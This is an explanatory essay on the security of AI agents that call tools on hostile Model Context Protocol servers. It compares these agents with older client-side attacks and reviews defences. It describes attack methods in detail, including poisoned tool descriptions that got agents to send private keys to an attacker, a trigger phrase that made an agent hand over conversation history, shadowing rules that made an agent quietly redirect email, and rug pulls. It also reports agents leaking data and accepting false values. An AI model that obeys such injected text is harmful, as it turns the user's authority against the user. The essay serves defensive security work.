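# AI agents as clients of hostile servers

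## Agents, tool servers and which side trusts the other

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads a request, calls a tool, reads the result, and continues until the task is done. Its tools may search files, query a database, send mail or move money, and many of them run on other people's machines. An agent that uses such a tool is a client, meaning that it sends requests to another program, the server, which answers them. Agents commonly connect to servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024.

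Use of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has grown quickly. The project counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits when it announced a new version in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security assessment of MCP servers on the open internet, cites registries that list more than 21,000 publicly reachable servers. Tools that change something in the outside world also rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026, according to Stein's analysis of 177,436 published tools, cited in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026).

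People who secure servers mostly worry about clients. A public server takes requests from anyone, often holds many people's data, and has no control over the program at the other end. Its operators therefore assume that any client may be hostile, so they check who is asking, reject malformed input and cap the number of requests. The trust direction is which side of a connection is assumed to be honest and which side has to defend itself. The rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lean towards the traditional direction, in which the server defends itself against the client. MCP's official page about tools uses MUST for requirements and SHOULD for recommendations. Servers MUST validate their inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise their outputs, while clients SHOULD validate a tool's results before passing them to the model. The only required check on a reply is therefore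 made by the server that wrote it, which can catch careless mistakes but doesn't protect the client from a hostile server.

In the reverse case, the client is honest but the server's reply may be hostile. Web browsers and mail readers have dealt with this for decades. An agent differs because it draws conclusions from the reply and acts on them with its user's authority.

### One session, step by step

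For example, a bookkeeper at a small firm might use an agent that can read the bookkeeper's private mail and has a tool that makes payments from the firm's account. A supplier runs an MCP server that customers use to fetch their invoices. The bookkeeper asks the agent to fetch this month's invoice and pay it.

The application on the bookkeeper's computer is the host. It runs the model, keeps the conversation and decides which servers to connect to. In the Model Context Protocol documentation's example, the host is Visual Studio Code, a program for writing software. The host creates a separate client for each server, and each client talks only to its own server. The bookkeeper's host has one client for mail, one for payments and one for the supplier. Before July 2026, a client and a server opened with a handshake and could keep a protocol-level session. The current version drops both, and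 each request now carries its own version number and feature list. "Session" is still a convenient word for the series of requests that make up one task.

Once the host has connected, each client asks its server for a list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a formal statement of the parameters the tool accepts. The host puts these into the model's context, which is all the text the model reads before producing its next output. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model picks tools by their descriptions and never sees the code behind them. Nobody has checked the descriptions by this stage either. According to the reading of the specification in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), servers declare their own capabilities, and neither the client nor a third party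 verifies them. A server can also label a tool as read-only or destructive, but a March 2026 blog post by the protocol's maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes every such label as a hint.

Now the model starts work. It requests the invoice tool, with a customer number and a month as arguments. The supplier's client sends the call, the server does whatever it does, and a tool result comes back: text, an image, a link, structured data. The host adds the result to the context and runs the model again, and the model chooses its next action, in this case a payment. Zhao and colleagues write the loop as pseudocode, which simplifies to two lines:

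```
action  ← model(tool descriptions, context, system prompt, user's query)
context ← context + action + tool result
```

The second line contains no filter. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a common design in current hosts.

The supplier's server receives very little of the session. Under the Model Context Protocol's design principles, the full conversation stays with the host, and no server should be able to see into another. The supplier therefore can't directly reach the mail or payment tools, but its reply enters the same context the model uses to decide what to do about mail and payments. *Jumping the line* (Trail of Bits, 2025) describes two consequences of this. A hostile server can use the model as a relay between servers that the protocol keeps apart. It can also influence the model before the user has a call to approve, because tool descriptions enter the context before any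 call is made.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model reads a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produces more of them. The host builds this sequence from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the tool descriptions and the results so far, and includes markers to show where each part begins. Developers train models to give some parts more weight than others, but this weighting is a learned tendency, and no separate channel carries only commands.

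Prompt injection is an attack in which a model follows text from an outside party as though its user had written it. The attack is called tool-output injection when the text arrives in a tool result, and tool poisoning when it arrives in a tool's description or parameter definitions. Simon Willison, a programmer who helped to popularise the term "prompt injection" in 2022, says the problem is that models will trust any text that sounds convincing.

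Mistaking data for instructions is an old problem in computing. In *AI Injection Attacks*, a post on the blog text/plain, Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft's Defender security software, compares the problem in language models with memory attacks, in which a program runs an attacker's data as code because both sit in the same memory. Processors eventually gained a way to mark regions of memory as data only. Lawrence says he does not know whether a similar division is possible for a language model, and notes that the common designs lack one.

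Ordinary input checking does not fill the gap. Software can confirm that an invoice total is a number and that a due date is a date, but a remarks field can hold any sentence, and whether that sentence is dangerous depends on how the model interprets it. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) says that the attacker exploits the model, whereas older attacks exploited the application's logic. It adds that most clients do not rigorously validate the descriptions they receive anyway.

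Recent models refuse many injected instructions, sometimes nearly all of them, as the experiments below show, but they are not guaranteed to refuse every one. Some papers, such as *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, overstate the weakness of these models by treating a model as unable to tell instructions from data, so that an injected instruction forces the call the attacker wants.

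An agent that follows an injected instruction becomes a confused deputy, a program that has legitimate authority and is tricked into misusing it by someone who lacks that authority. If a bookkeeper's agent pays a fraudster, the bank receives a valid order from an authorised customer.

### Where a hostile reply comes from

The simplest case is a server that was malicious from the start. Zhao and colleagues build their threat model on it. An attacker writes a useful-looking server, publishes it on a public platform with an appealing name, and waits for people to install it. Everyone else in the model is honest, the host and client work correctly, and the server itself obeys the protocol. In the invoice example, somebody has set up a server under the supplier's name and the bookkeeper has connected to the wrong one. (A server that runs on the user's own computer can also do damage with its own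 code, without misleading any model. That is the familiar problem of malicious software.)

A server can also turn malicious after the user has approved it. If it changes its tools, security researchers call the change a rug pull. Zhao and colleagues describe how this can happen when the host's configuration fetches the newest version of the server at every launch, so a user who read the code in March may be running different code in April. A server can also keep its tool descriptions and alter only its results. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) models this as a server that returns the honest reply r_t at each step t < N, and a corrupted version of it from step N onwards. The server is hostile from the start if N = 0, but for any larger N, an inspection that ends before step N will find only honest replies. The switch may happen because an intruder has taken over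 a previously honest server.

In the third possibility, the server is honest. Suppose the invoice has a remarks field that the delivery company fills in, and the supplier's software copies it faithfully. Whoever writes the remark can then put text into the agent's context. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) adopts a threat model of this kind, in which the server runs its tools exactly as published and the adversary cannot modify its code, yet the outputs can still mislead the model because nothing verifies them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) ranks the parties by trust, with the host at the top, then the client, then the server, and the outside services that a server draws on at the bottom. The ranking is sensible, but it is lost in the reply, because the delivery company's words arrive as part of the supplier's answer and the protocol does not track where they came from.

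Vetting a server carefully before connecting may expose an impostor, but it gives no protection if the server changes later. This is why *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) takes a census of how MCP servers change over time. Vetting also doesn't help when a trustworthy server delivers a stranger's text, since the server would rightly pass the check. Lawrence makes the same objection to lists of trustworthy websites, because reputable sites are full of comments, advertisements and snippets that other people wrote.

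### What a hostile reply can do

The reply can redirect the agent's actions. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a user asks for a flight, the agent books it, and the booking tool's result gets the agent to reserve a particular hotel as well. The bookkeeper's agent might similarly make a second payment that nobody requested.

A hostile server can also make the agent leak data. Zhao and colleagues describe a memo tool that saves the user's memo as asked, then returns a result that gets the agent to email the memo to an outside address. In the invoice case, the agent could send the supplier's server passages from the bookkeeper's private email as an argument in its next call. Willison warns against combining private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out, and the bookkeeper's agent has all three as soon as it connects.

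The server's reply can also be false. If the bookkeeper asks the agent to pay an invoice, the server can return one that looks normal but gives the wrong bank account. The agent pays it, and the money is lost. The reply contains no instruction for a filter to find, so strictly speaking this is not prompt injection.

False answers have drawn less attention than injected commands, but one study suggests they work better. Rostamzadeh and colleagues ran six models on 360 tasks with servers that turned hostile partway through. They measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, counting only sessions in which the agent had taken in the hostile reply. When the server reversed the meaning of a value, between 67.5% and 100% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. When it tried to make the agent seek secrets outside the task, between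 5.3% and 11.4% succeeded. A slower variant that gathered secrets over several calls had success rates ranging from zero with GPT-5 to 54.8% with Claude Opus 4.8. They conclude that the main practical danger is silent sabotage of the work, rather than a hijacked agent.

The contrast is large enough to take seriously, with some reservations. All the tasks were lookups, so no money was lost and no agent faced an irreversible step that might have made it hesitate. The overall success rate of 69.5% includes a variant in which the server just withheld data, which can stop an agent from answering but hardly deceives it. Rostamzadeh and colleagues credit the honest opening phase with disarming the agents, but they leave to future work how success varies with N. Without that comparison, the false data alone might account for the result. Leaks were common in two variants where the server removed the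 markings that show an agent how to handle sensitive fields. Those attacks, which also contained no command, succeeded in 90.8% and 94.3% of sessions on average.

Why models accept false values is a question that Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied without any attacker, over more than ten million trials. One of their illustrations is the sum 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, with a calculator that reports 137. They write q(y) for the probability a model gives to answer y before it sees the outside value, and p(y) for the probability afterwards, and propose

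p(y) ∝ q(y)^w · exp φ(y),

where φ is zero except at the answer that the outside source proposes. The weight w measures how far the model holds to its earlier view. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would have w = 1. On arithmetic the models they measured came out between 0.20 and 0.65, and lower when the value arrived as a tool's observation than when a user stated it. One consequence is that the most persuasive errors are those the model was already inclined to make. A more troubling result concerns checking. In logic problems, models that had correctly judged a proposed answer invalid went on to adopt it in 93% to 100% of cases. Asking the same model whether a reply looks right is therefore weak protection, unless something makes the verdict count.

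*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) found less evidence than expected that models defer to tools as such. Claude Opus 5 had to give the colour code of a named item or abstain. When a tool result supplied a wrong code, the model adopted it in 14 of 24 trials, and in 15 of 24 when the record was labelled as unchecked. A repeat four days later gave only 7 of 24. But when Bronder announced the records in advance and put the wrong code in ordinary text, the model adopted it in 60 of 60 trials, compared with 57 for the tool result. The model had no other information about the code, so accepting the record was arguably a fair reading of the task.

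In a separate run, Bronder gave the model a second tool that could verify the code. The model used it every time and adopted none of 96 false codes. The run tested one model on one artificial task, with different instructions from the other runs, so it does not measure how much a verifier helps in general. It does suggest checking a server's claims against records the server can no longer alter, such as the account number on the supplier's earlier invoices in the bookkeeper's mail.

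## What earlier attacks on clients teach, and where the comparison fails

Client software faced hostile servers long before AI agents existed. Engineers learned, often after an attack, how a server's reply could harm the client that requested it, and they have permanently fixed many of those flaws. If agents fail in the same ways, the same fixes may work for them too, though how far this is true depends heavily on the kind of failure.

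### Faults in the code that reads a reply

The code a client uses to parse a server's reply can contain bugs. In February 2016, engineers at Google and Red Hat disclosed one in glibc, a library that most Linux programs rely on. The library queries a name server to turn a name, such as a website's, into a network address. It reserved 2,048 bytes for the answer and was supposed to allocate more memory for longer ones. Under certain conditions it used the wrong block of memory, so a long answer from a hostile server could overwrite neighbouring memory and let the attacker run code on the client. A patch corrected the memory handling.

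An agent's host is ordinary software and can have bugs of this kind, including in its MCP client code. Agentic browsers, which are web browsers with a built-in agent, also inherit the bugs of the browser they are built on. According to Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 2026), many of them run on versions of Chromium, the open-source base of Google's Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security patches. An injected instruction could send the agent to a page that exploits a vulnerability that already has a patch.

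Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, describes some mistakes in MCP tools as easy to fix, such as passing untrusted text unescaped to the operating system's command line. For these bugs the comparison with older software is exact, because a patch can make the tool handle the text correctly whatever the model does.

### Replies that run as code

A web page mixes text with scripts, small programs that the browser runs. In cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker gets a script into a page on someone else's site, and the visitor's browser runs it as though it came from the site. In October 2005 Samy Kamkar put such a script into his profile on the social network MySpace. The script made anyone who viewed the profile add Kamkar as a friend and copied itself into the viewer's own profile, spreading to more than a million profiles in about a day. MySpace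 already filtered scripts out of profiles, but browsers ran some forms of script that the filter missed. Encoding users' text so that the browser can only display it is more reliable than filtering.

Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021, let attackers compromise servers by making them act as clients. The flaw was in Log4j, a library that many Java programs used for logging. If a logged message contained a certain kind of reference, Log4j looked it up on whatever server the message named, and the response could make the program load and run code from that server. The maintainers removed these lookups from log messages and disabled the underlying mechanism by default.

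Some chatbots have allowed attacks almost identical to cross-site scripting. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), a report based on a security workshop, describes a text file that caused DeepSeek's chatbot to produce a script. The script ran in the victim's browser and sent the attacker the token that kept the victim logged in. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) treats such cases as the same flaw exploited in a new way, because the page displays untrusted content unsafely and the model only produces that content. The established fix for cross-site scripting therefore works here too.

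Removing the feature that attackers exploit works less well when the model itself acts on the reply. Log4j could drop its lookups because few programs needed them in log messages, but an agent that ignored everything it learned along the way would be of little use. Christodorescu and colleagues compare prompt injection to dynamic code loading, in which a program fetches new code while it is running, and point out that an agent often needs to do something similar. A tool's documentation has to change the agent's behaviour, or the agent could never learn to use the tool. In one of their examples, a user asks for a summary of an issue in a software project, and the agent finds that the issue depends on another one and summarises both. Nobody told it to, but most users would be pleased.

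### Servers that ask for more than the client offered

MySQL has a command that loads a file from the client's disk into a database table. The server reads the command and then requests the file from the client by name. Kneschke (2007) reported in *--local-infile=0 checks can be bypassed by sending a FETCH LOCAL FILE response* that a fake server could request any file the client could read, whatever command the client had sent. Clients had a setting to turn the feature off, but they only passed it on to the server and relied on the server to enforce it.

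This is a plain mistake about which side to trust, and the developers corrected it in 2008 by moving the check into the client. According to their changelog, the client now sends a file only in answer to its own load command, and only if the feature is on. Later versions turned the feature off by default and let a client limit it to one directory. The plan for that limit, MySQL's *Client library safe LOAD DATA LOCAL INFILE paths/directories*, treats the client as the side at risk and makes it responsible for handling that risk. Yet *Security Considerations for LOAD DATA LOCAL*, in the current MySQL manual, still warns that a modified server could answer any command with a request for a file, and advises that clients not connect to untrusted servers.

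Sintonen (2019), in *SCP client multiple vulnerabilities*, found similar misplaced trust in scp, a program for copying files between computers. The user names the files, but the server chooses what to send, and many clients barely checked that the two matched. The weakness dated back to rcp, a program from 1983. A hostile server could send an extra file that would run the next time the victim opened a command line, along with control codes that hid the extra transfer from the victim's screen. OpenSSH, the most widely used version, fixed the file-name flaw in release 8.0. Arch Linux's *CVE-2019-6111* lists that release with an advisory from April 2019.

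Sintonen also offered a patch, but warned that it might cause problems if the two computers interpreted wildcards (patterns such as "every file ending in .txt") differently. The client can only check a reply against a request if it knows exactly what the request meant, and even a wildcard is somewhat ambiguous.

Deciding which of a server's requests to refuse is harder for an agent than for a MySQL client. Willison gives a simplified version of an attack by the security company Invariant Labs. A tool for adding two numbers also has a text field, and the tool's description instructs the model to fill that field with a private file. This closely resembles the MySQL attack, and the matching fix would be for the host to withhold anything the task doesn't require. But suppose the bookkeeper has asked the agent to fetch this month's invoice and pay it. The supplier's server may reasonably ask for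 a customer number, and perhaps for a purchase order. If it asks for last month's emails about a disputed bill, the agent can't tell from the bookkeeper's request whether to send them.

Christodorescu and colleagues describe a simpler counterpart to the hidden transfer, in which injected text made command-line tools built on a language model print terminal control codes. These codes could tamper with the clipboard or leak data. Software can strip them from the output before it reaches the terminal, so the scp fix also applies here.

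### Misuse of the client's authority

Hardy named the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using a story from about 1977. Hardy worked at Tymshare, which sold time on its computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When one customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because it had permission to write to that directory.

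Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to indicate which it was using for which file. A list of forbidden file names wouldn't have been enough, because somebody would have had to update it with every new sensitive file. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to replace file names with capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and carry permission to use it.

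Hardy also observed that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when someone gave the compiler its extra permission. Similarly, when a user adds a payment tool to an agent that could previously only read mail, a sentence in an email can now lead the agent to spend the user's money, even though neither the agent nor the mail has changed.

Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) is the web's best-known version. A hostile page makes the visitor's browser send a request to another site, such as a bank, where the visitor is logged in. The browser automatically attaches the cookie that identifies the visitor, so the bank treats the request as the customer's own. Sites now commonly require a secret value that a forged request lacks, and can also tell browsers not to attach cookies to requests that come from other sites.

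Researchers don't agree on which misled agents count as confused deputies. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a narrow definition. If R is the set of permitted pairs of party and resource, the agent is a confused deputy when

(user, resource) ∉ R but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

An employee who gets the company's agent to reveal everyone's salaries fits this definition. The bookkeeper's case doesn't, because the bookkeeper is allowed to make payments and the supplier is not. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) includes cases like the bookkeeper's, which it describes as untrusted content borrowing the user's authority. The difference matters because limiting an agent to its user's own permissions would protect the salaries but would not prevent the payment fraud.

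### How browsers contain a hostile page

Browsers let people open a hostile page and their bank side by side, and usually no harm comes of it. The main reason is the same-origin policy. As Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, define it, the origin of a page w is

o(w) = (scheme, host name, port),

where the scheme is, for example, http or https, and the port is a number that identifies a service on the host. A script running on page k may read data belonging to page s only if o(k) = o(s). The match has to be exact, so two pages that differ only in using http and https have different origins. A person who copies something from one page and pastes it into another doesn't break the policy, which covers only what scripts do automatically.

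Browsers add further barriers. Sandboxing confines outside content, such as an advertisement, to a frame with reduced powers. A content security policy lists the places from which a site's pages may load scripts, and the browser refuses scripts from anywhere else. Subresource integrity lets the browser check that an outside script hasn't changed since the site's developer approved it, which would catch the script equivalent of a rug pull. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that agents lack both a reliable way to tell where an instruction came from and a firm sandbox inside the model's context to hold untrusted text. A browser knows where a script came from, usually because the page gives its address, but the source of an instruction in a model's context is hard to establish.

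An agent can also carry data across existing barriers between sites. It reads one page, keeps the contents in its context and types them into another page, and the browser detects no script. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven agentic browsers early in 2026. They stole data across origins on ChatGPT Atlas, and found that Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet met the preconditions for such a theft if a prompt injection succeeded. They conclude that the same-origin policy in such browsers is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Brave, Edge and Firefox offered stronger protection, but their agents could do less.

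### The Trail of Bits study and its proposal

Trail of Bits, a security company, attacked several agentic browsers, which it doesn't name because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure. It divides the agent's environment into four trust zones: the conversation, the outside servers that run the model, the sites the user visits (each its own zone), and the rest of the internet. It then sorts harmful data transfers between zones into four classes.

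| Class | What happens | What Trail of Bits demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | Untrusted text enters the conversation | A document made the agent name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon |
| Context in | Private data from a site enters the conversation | The agent read personal details from a site where the user was logged in |
| Reverse context in | The conversation changes the user's state on a site | The agent logged the user in to an account the attacker controlled |
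| Context out | Data from the conversation leaves in a request | The agent put details from the chat into a web address and opened it |

The worst attacks combine classes. A hostile page can use injection, context in and context out together to take data from another site, which Trail of Bits calls functionally identical to cross-site request forgery. The comparison arguably understates the danger, because the agent reads the other site's response and passes it to the attacker. In an ordinary forgery, the attacker can send a request in the victim's name, but the same-origin policy keeps them from reading the response.

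Trail of Bits shows that these attacks are possible but gives no success rates. Wang and colleagues measured success rates on five agentic browsers, mostly with artificial pages. The agent first handled private data on one page and then visited another that contained an injection. In the open-source browser BrowserOS running GPT-5.4, hand-written injections in imitation Reddit posts and comments leaked the data in 3% to 42% of runs, depending on the kind of site the data came from. Injections in imitation Google Forms leaked it in 81% to 100% of runs. The gap may exist because the attacker controlled the whole form but only part of the Reddit page, although a form also gives an agent an obvious reason to enter information.

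As a longer-term defence, Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to the chat. The browser would list every origin whose content had entered the chat. If the list were empty, the agent could send requests anywhere. If it held one origin, the agent could send requests only to that origin. If it held two or more, the agent could send no requests, because nobody could tell which origin had influenced the model's output.

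The rule is easy to enforce and doesn't depend on the model resisting attacks. It would also stop much legitimate work. If the bookkeeper's agent checked the supplier's invoice against earlier ones in the mail, it would have two origins on its list and couldn't make the payment, whether it was legitimate or fraudulent. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) assumes that agents must work across sites, such as by collecting ingredients on one and filling a shopping cart on another.

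Chrome's design therefore gives each task its own set of permitted origins, some that the agent may only read and others that it may also act on. A separate checker that never sees web page content decides whether the task needs an origin. Google first built a simpler version that listed only origins the agent could both read and act on. Even the full design would only partly help the bookkeeper, because it would keep the agent away from unrelated sites, but the task involves both the supplier and the bank, so the agent could still carry a false account number from one to the other.

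Wang and colleagues try a different compromise, called SOPGuard. It labels data with its origin, carries the labels over to anything the agent derives from that data, and asks the user before the agent writes anything to a page with a different origin. In their tests, violations fell to zero with no measurable loss of usefulness, and running time rose by 2% to 6%. But SOPGuard depends on the agent's own judgement of which earlier data a new piece of text came from. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 judged this well, scoring at least 0.955 out of 1 for overlap with the correct labels. A stricter alternative, attaching every origin seen so far, scored badly and would have produced many needless warnings. A transfer that the user approves also no longer counts as a violation, so in daily use the protection depends on people reading the warning before they click.

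### Without a grammar to rely on

The most serious objection to the comparison concerns how the older injection attacks were stopped. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form, the website pastes it into a command written in the database language SQL, and part of the text runs as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the values to the database separately. The database then treats a value as a value whatever characters it contains, because SQL's grammar defines where a command ends.

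In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls the comparison between the two attacks dangerous because it leads people to expect a similar fix. Detectors, special training and markers around untrusted text try to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a system that only predicts the next token. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection as programmers can eliminate SQL injection, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", unlike Hardy's deputy, which could be fixed.

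*Building Browser Agents* (2025) makes the same distinction between attacks on strict parsers and attacks on how a model interprets meaning. In *Prismata*, Villa and Tan (2026) coin the term "cross-site prompting" after cross-site scripting, but write that the old defences do not transfer because no input filter can separate instructions from data in ordinary language. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast models with processors, which always enforce the rule against running marked data as code. A model trained to ignore instructions in data does so only with some probability, and if it resists 99% of attempts, an attacker can look for the remaining 1%.

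*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), by contrast, presents prompt injection as a modern form of the classical attacks, and mentions HOUYI, an early attack method whose inventors modelled it on SQL injection. Eric Lawrence, writing on text/plain, also groups prompt injection with the older injection attacks, under the heading "Nothing New Under the Sun". But his history suggests that having a grammar isn't enough to prevent injection. Web pages have one, yet Internet Explorer and Chrome still added filters against cross-site scripting, and content security policies protect only the sites that opt in.

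David C's point that a model works by predicting tokens doesn't prove that nobody could build one with a dependable boundary. Christodorescu and colleagues list such a model as an open research problem, though they call proofs of security on top of a probabilistic component "perhaps impossible". The practical warning holds even if such a model is possible, because nobody can currently offer the guarantee that a parameterised query gives, and anyone who designs an agent as if it had that guarantee is taking a risk. Christodorescu and colleagues also point out that even a perfect boundary wouldn't be enough, because a model that uses data must let the data influence what it does.

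The comparison with earlier clients is more useful for limiting the damage than for keeping hostile text out. Christodorescu and colleagues examine eleven attacks on real agents and find that in every one, information flowed where it shouldn't have. They chose the cases as illustrations, so the count is weak evidence about attacks in general, but several of the remedies are familiar from earlier clients. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, asked for approval before running many commands that could contact unknown machines, but it ran one simple network command without asking, and an injection used that command to leak secrets. Restricting the addresses the command may contact doesn't require knowing how the model reasoned.

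Others have borrowed from old security designs with some success. *ceLLMate* (2025), a sandbox for browser agents, is inspired by smartphone and web permissions. It checks requests leaving the browser and can, for example, refuse a purchase above a set price. Villa and Tan reject the defences against cross-site scripting and base their own on a 1977 model for protecting trusted data from untrusted data. Their defence hides or locks the parts of a page that a task doesn't need. In their main tests, it cut the attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. The agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 29.9% to 26.6%.

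David C's own advice also relies on limits outside the model. It includes a rule, which came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, once the bookkeeper's agent had read the invoice, it could do only what the supplier may do. The supplier may not move money out of the firm's account, so the bookkeeper would have to approve the payment.

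## What the protocol and client code let a server do

The MCP specification and client code show which messages a server may send, where those messages end up and who has to approve them. From this we can tell which attacks a client must be ready for, but not how often a model obeys a hostile message.

Model Context Protocol's overview of its specification includes the principle that hosts must obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool. This "must" is not binding, because it is in lower case and the page defines the word as binding only in capitals. The maintainers add that MCP cannot enforce such principles itself. The binding rules are on the pages about individual features, such as Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), and many of them leave the client a choice.

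| Stage | What the server supplies | What the client has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a local server | A program that runs on the user's computer | For one-click set-up, MUST show the full command and get approval |
| Listing tools | Names, descriptions and parameter definitions | SHOULD make clear which tools the model can use |
| Calling a tool | Nothing yet, as the client sends the arguments | SHOULD show the arguments and let the user refuse |
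| Returning a result | Text, images, audio, links or an error message | SHOULD validate the result before the model reads it |
| Elicitation | A question for the user | MUST show which server is asking and let the user decline |
| Sampling | A prompt for the client's model | SHOULD let the user refuse, edit the prompt and review the output |

### Starting a local server

Many MCP servers are programs the host starts on the user's computer. Host and server usually exchange messages over stdio, the standard text channels an operating system gives every program. Wiz's *Research Briefing* compares installing a local server to installing software through a package manager, because both run someone else's code on the machine. A hostile local server can therefore read files as soon as it starts.

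Some hosts let a user add a local server by clicking a link that contains the start-up command. Delimarsky (2025), in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, warned that a host could run such a command without the user seeing it, and proposed a compulsory consent dialog. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* now requires the host to display a consent dialog that shows the whole command, warns that it could be dangerous and lets the user cancel. It only recommends running the server in a sandbox with limited access to files and the network.

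The dialog is a weak check because a start-up command often names a package to download and run, so the user sees the package's name but not its code. Delimarsky acknowledges that people may approve a harmful command despite the warning, and that a skilled attacker can make a harmful command look ordinary. The requirement also covers only one-click installation, so it doesn't help a user who copies a command from a web page into the host's settings.

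### Poisoned tool descriptions

A remote server doesn't run its code on the user's machine, but its tool descriptions reach the model as soon as the host fetches them. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs named attacks through these descriptions "tool poisoning". Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) reports a test on Cursor, a popular coding assistant, using the addition tool that Willison later simplified. Cursor's agent read a private key for logging in to remote computers and the user's MCP settings file, which typically holds credentials for other servers. It sent both to the hostile server as an argument to the addition tool.

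Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog showed a simplified summary, and even the expanded view hid the argument that contained the key. The specification recommends showing a tool's inputs to prevent such leaks, and a client that followed this advice would have shown the key. The user would still have had to notice it, and Invariant Labs points out that a model can encode stolen data so that nobody recognises it.

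Users also have little chance to spot the poisoned description. A client can follow the recommendation about listing tools by showing users only their names, while the model reads the full descriptions. The rules require clients to treat a tool's labels, such as "read-only", as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. However, according to the Model Context Protocol maintainers' blog post on these labels, each client decides how much weight to give them. A description is harder to discount than a label because the model needs it to use the tool.

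A hostile server can do harm even if the agent never calls its tools, an attack Trail of Bits calls line jumping. In its example, a tool description made a false claim about the user's operating system. The model then altered ordinary commands so that they opened the user's home directory to everyone on the computer. The hosts that followed the description included Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application. A host might ask the user to approve the altered command, but Trail of Bits doubts that this would help much, because several coding assistants let people switch off such approvals and people often ask for help with commands they don't understand well.

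Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* describes a poisoned tool that does nothing until a chosen phrase appears in the conversation. The model then calls the tool and passes it everything said so far. The trigger can be a phrase as common as "thank you". It can also be a pattern, such as a bank account number, so that the server collects mostly valuable conversations. Somebody who tried the tool briefly before installing it could easily miss the attack. Unlike line jumping, the attack requires a call to the hostile server, so a client that displays the full arguments gives the user a chance to stop it.

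### Shadowing and rug pulls

In a shadowing attack, a tool description from one server changes how the agent uses another server's tools. In its second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that sent email and a hostile one with a tool for adding numbers. That tool's description contained a false rule about how email worked on that system. The agent then sent every message to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The attacker's address appeared only in the arguments of the email call, and the agent didn't mention it.

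The attack works because nothing in the shared context stops one server's text from applying to another server's tools. In the bookkeeper's case, the supplier's server could include a false rule for using the payment tool. The bookkeeper would then see a payment request from a trusted tool, with only the account number wrong.

Two servers may both offer a tool called "search", because tool names are unique only within one server, according to the Model Context Protocol page on tools. Clients SHOULD tell such tools apart, for instance by adding a server identifier to each name. They SHOULD NOT rely on the name a server gives itself, because another server can use the same one.

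The rules also make rug pulls possible by letting a server change its tool list over time. The server SHOULD notify clients that have subscribed to such changes, but a hostile server can simply not do so. The page on tools also doesn't require a client to ask the user again when a description changes. Since July 2026, the list must not vary between connections or as a side effect of earlier requests. It may still vary with the user's credentials, so that users see only the tools they are entitled to use. An auditor with one account may therefore see a different list from a customer with another.

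Later in April 2025, the same company combined a rug pull with shadowing in a demonstration against an agent connected to WhatsApp. The hostile server offered a harmless tool, then replaced its description after the user had approved it. The new description changed how the agent used the trusted WhatsApp server, so the agent sent the user's message history to the attacker's number. Because the data left through WhatsApp, blocking traffic to the hostile server wouldn't have prevented the theft.

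These demonstrations come from companies that sell security products or services, and they involve a few hosts and models from 2025. They prove that the routes exist, but not that a current model would usually follow the same text.

### Results and other text from the server

Once the agent calls a tool, the result enters the context without user approval. The consent principles in the specification's overview cover data sent to a server and actions the agent takes, but not incoming text.

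When a tool fails, the protocol's rules are that the client SHOULD pass the error to the model so that it can correct its call and try again. In the official example, the error message is that a departure date must be in the future. A client can't simply train its model to ignore instructions in errors, because a legitimate error is supposed to change what the model does next. A hostile server could return an error claiming that a call failed because some private detail was missing.

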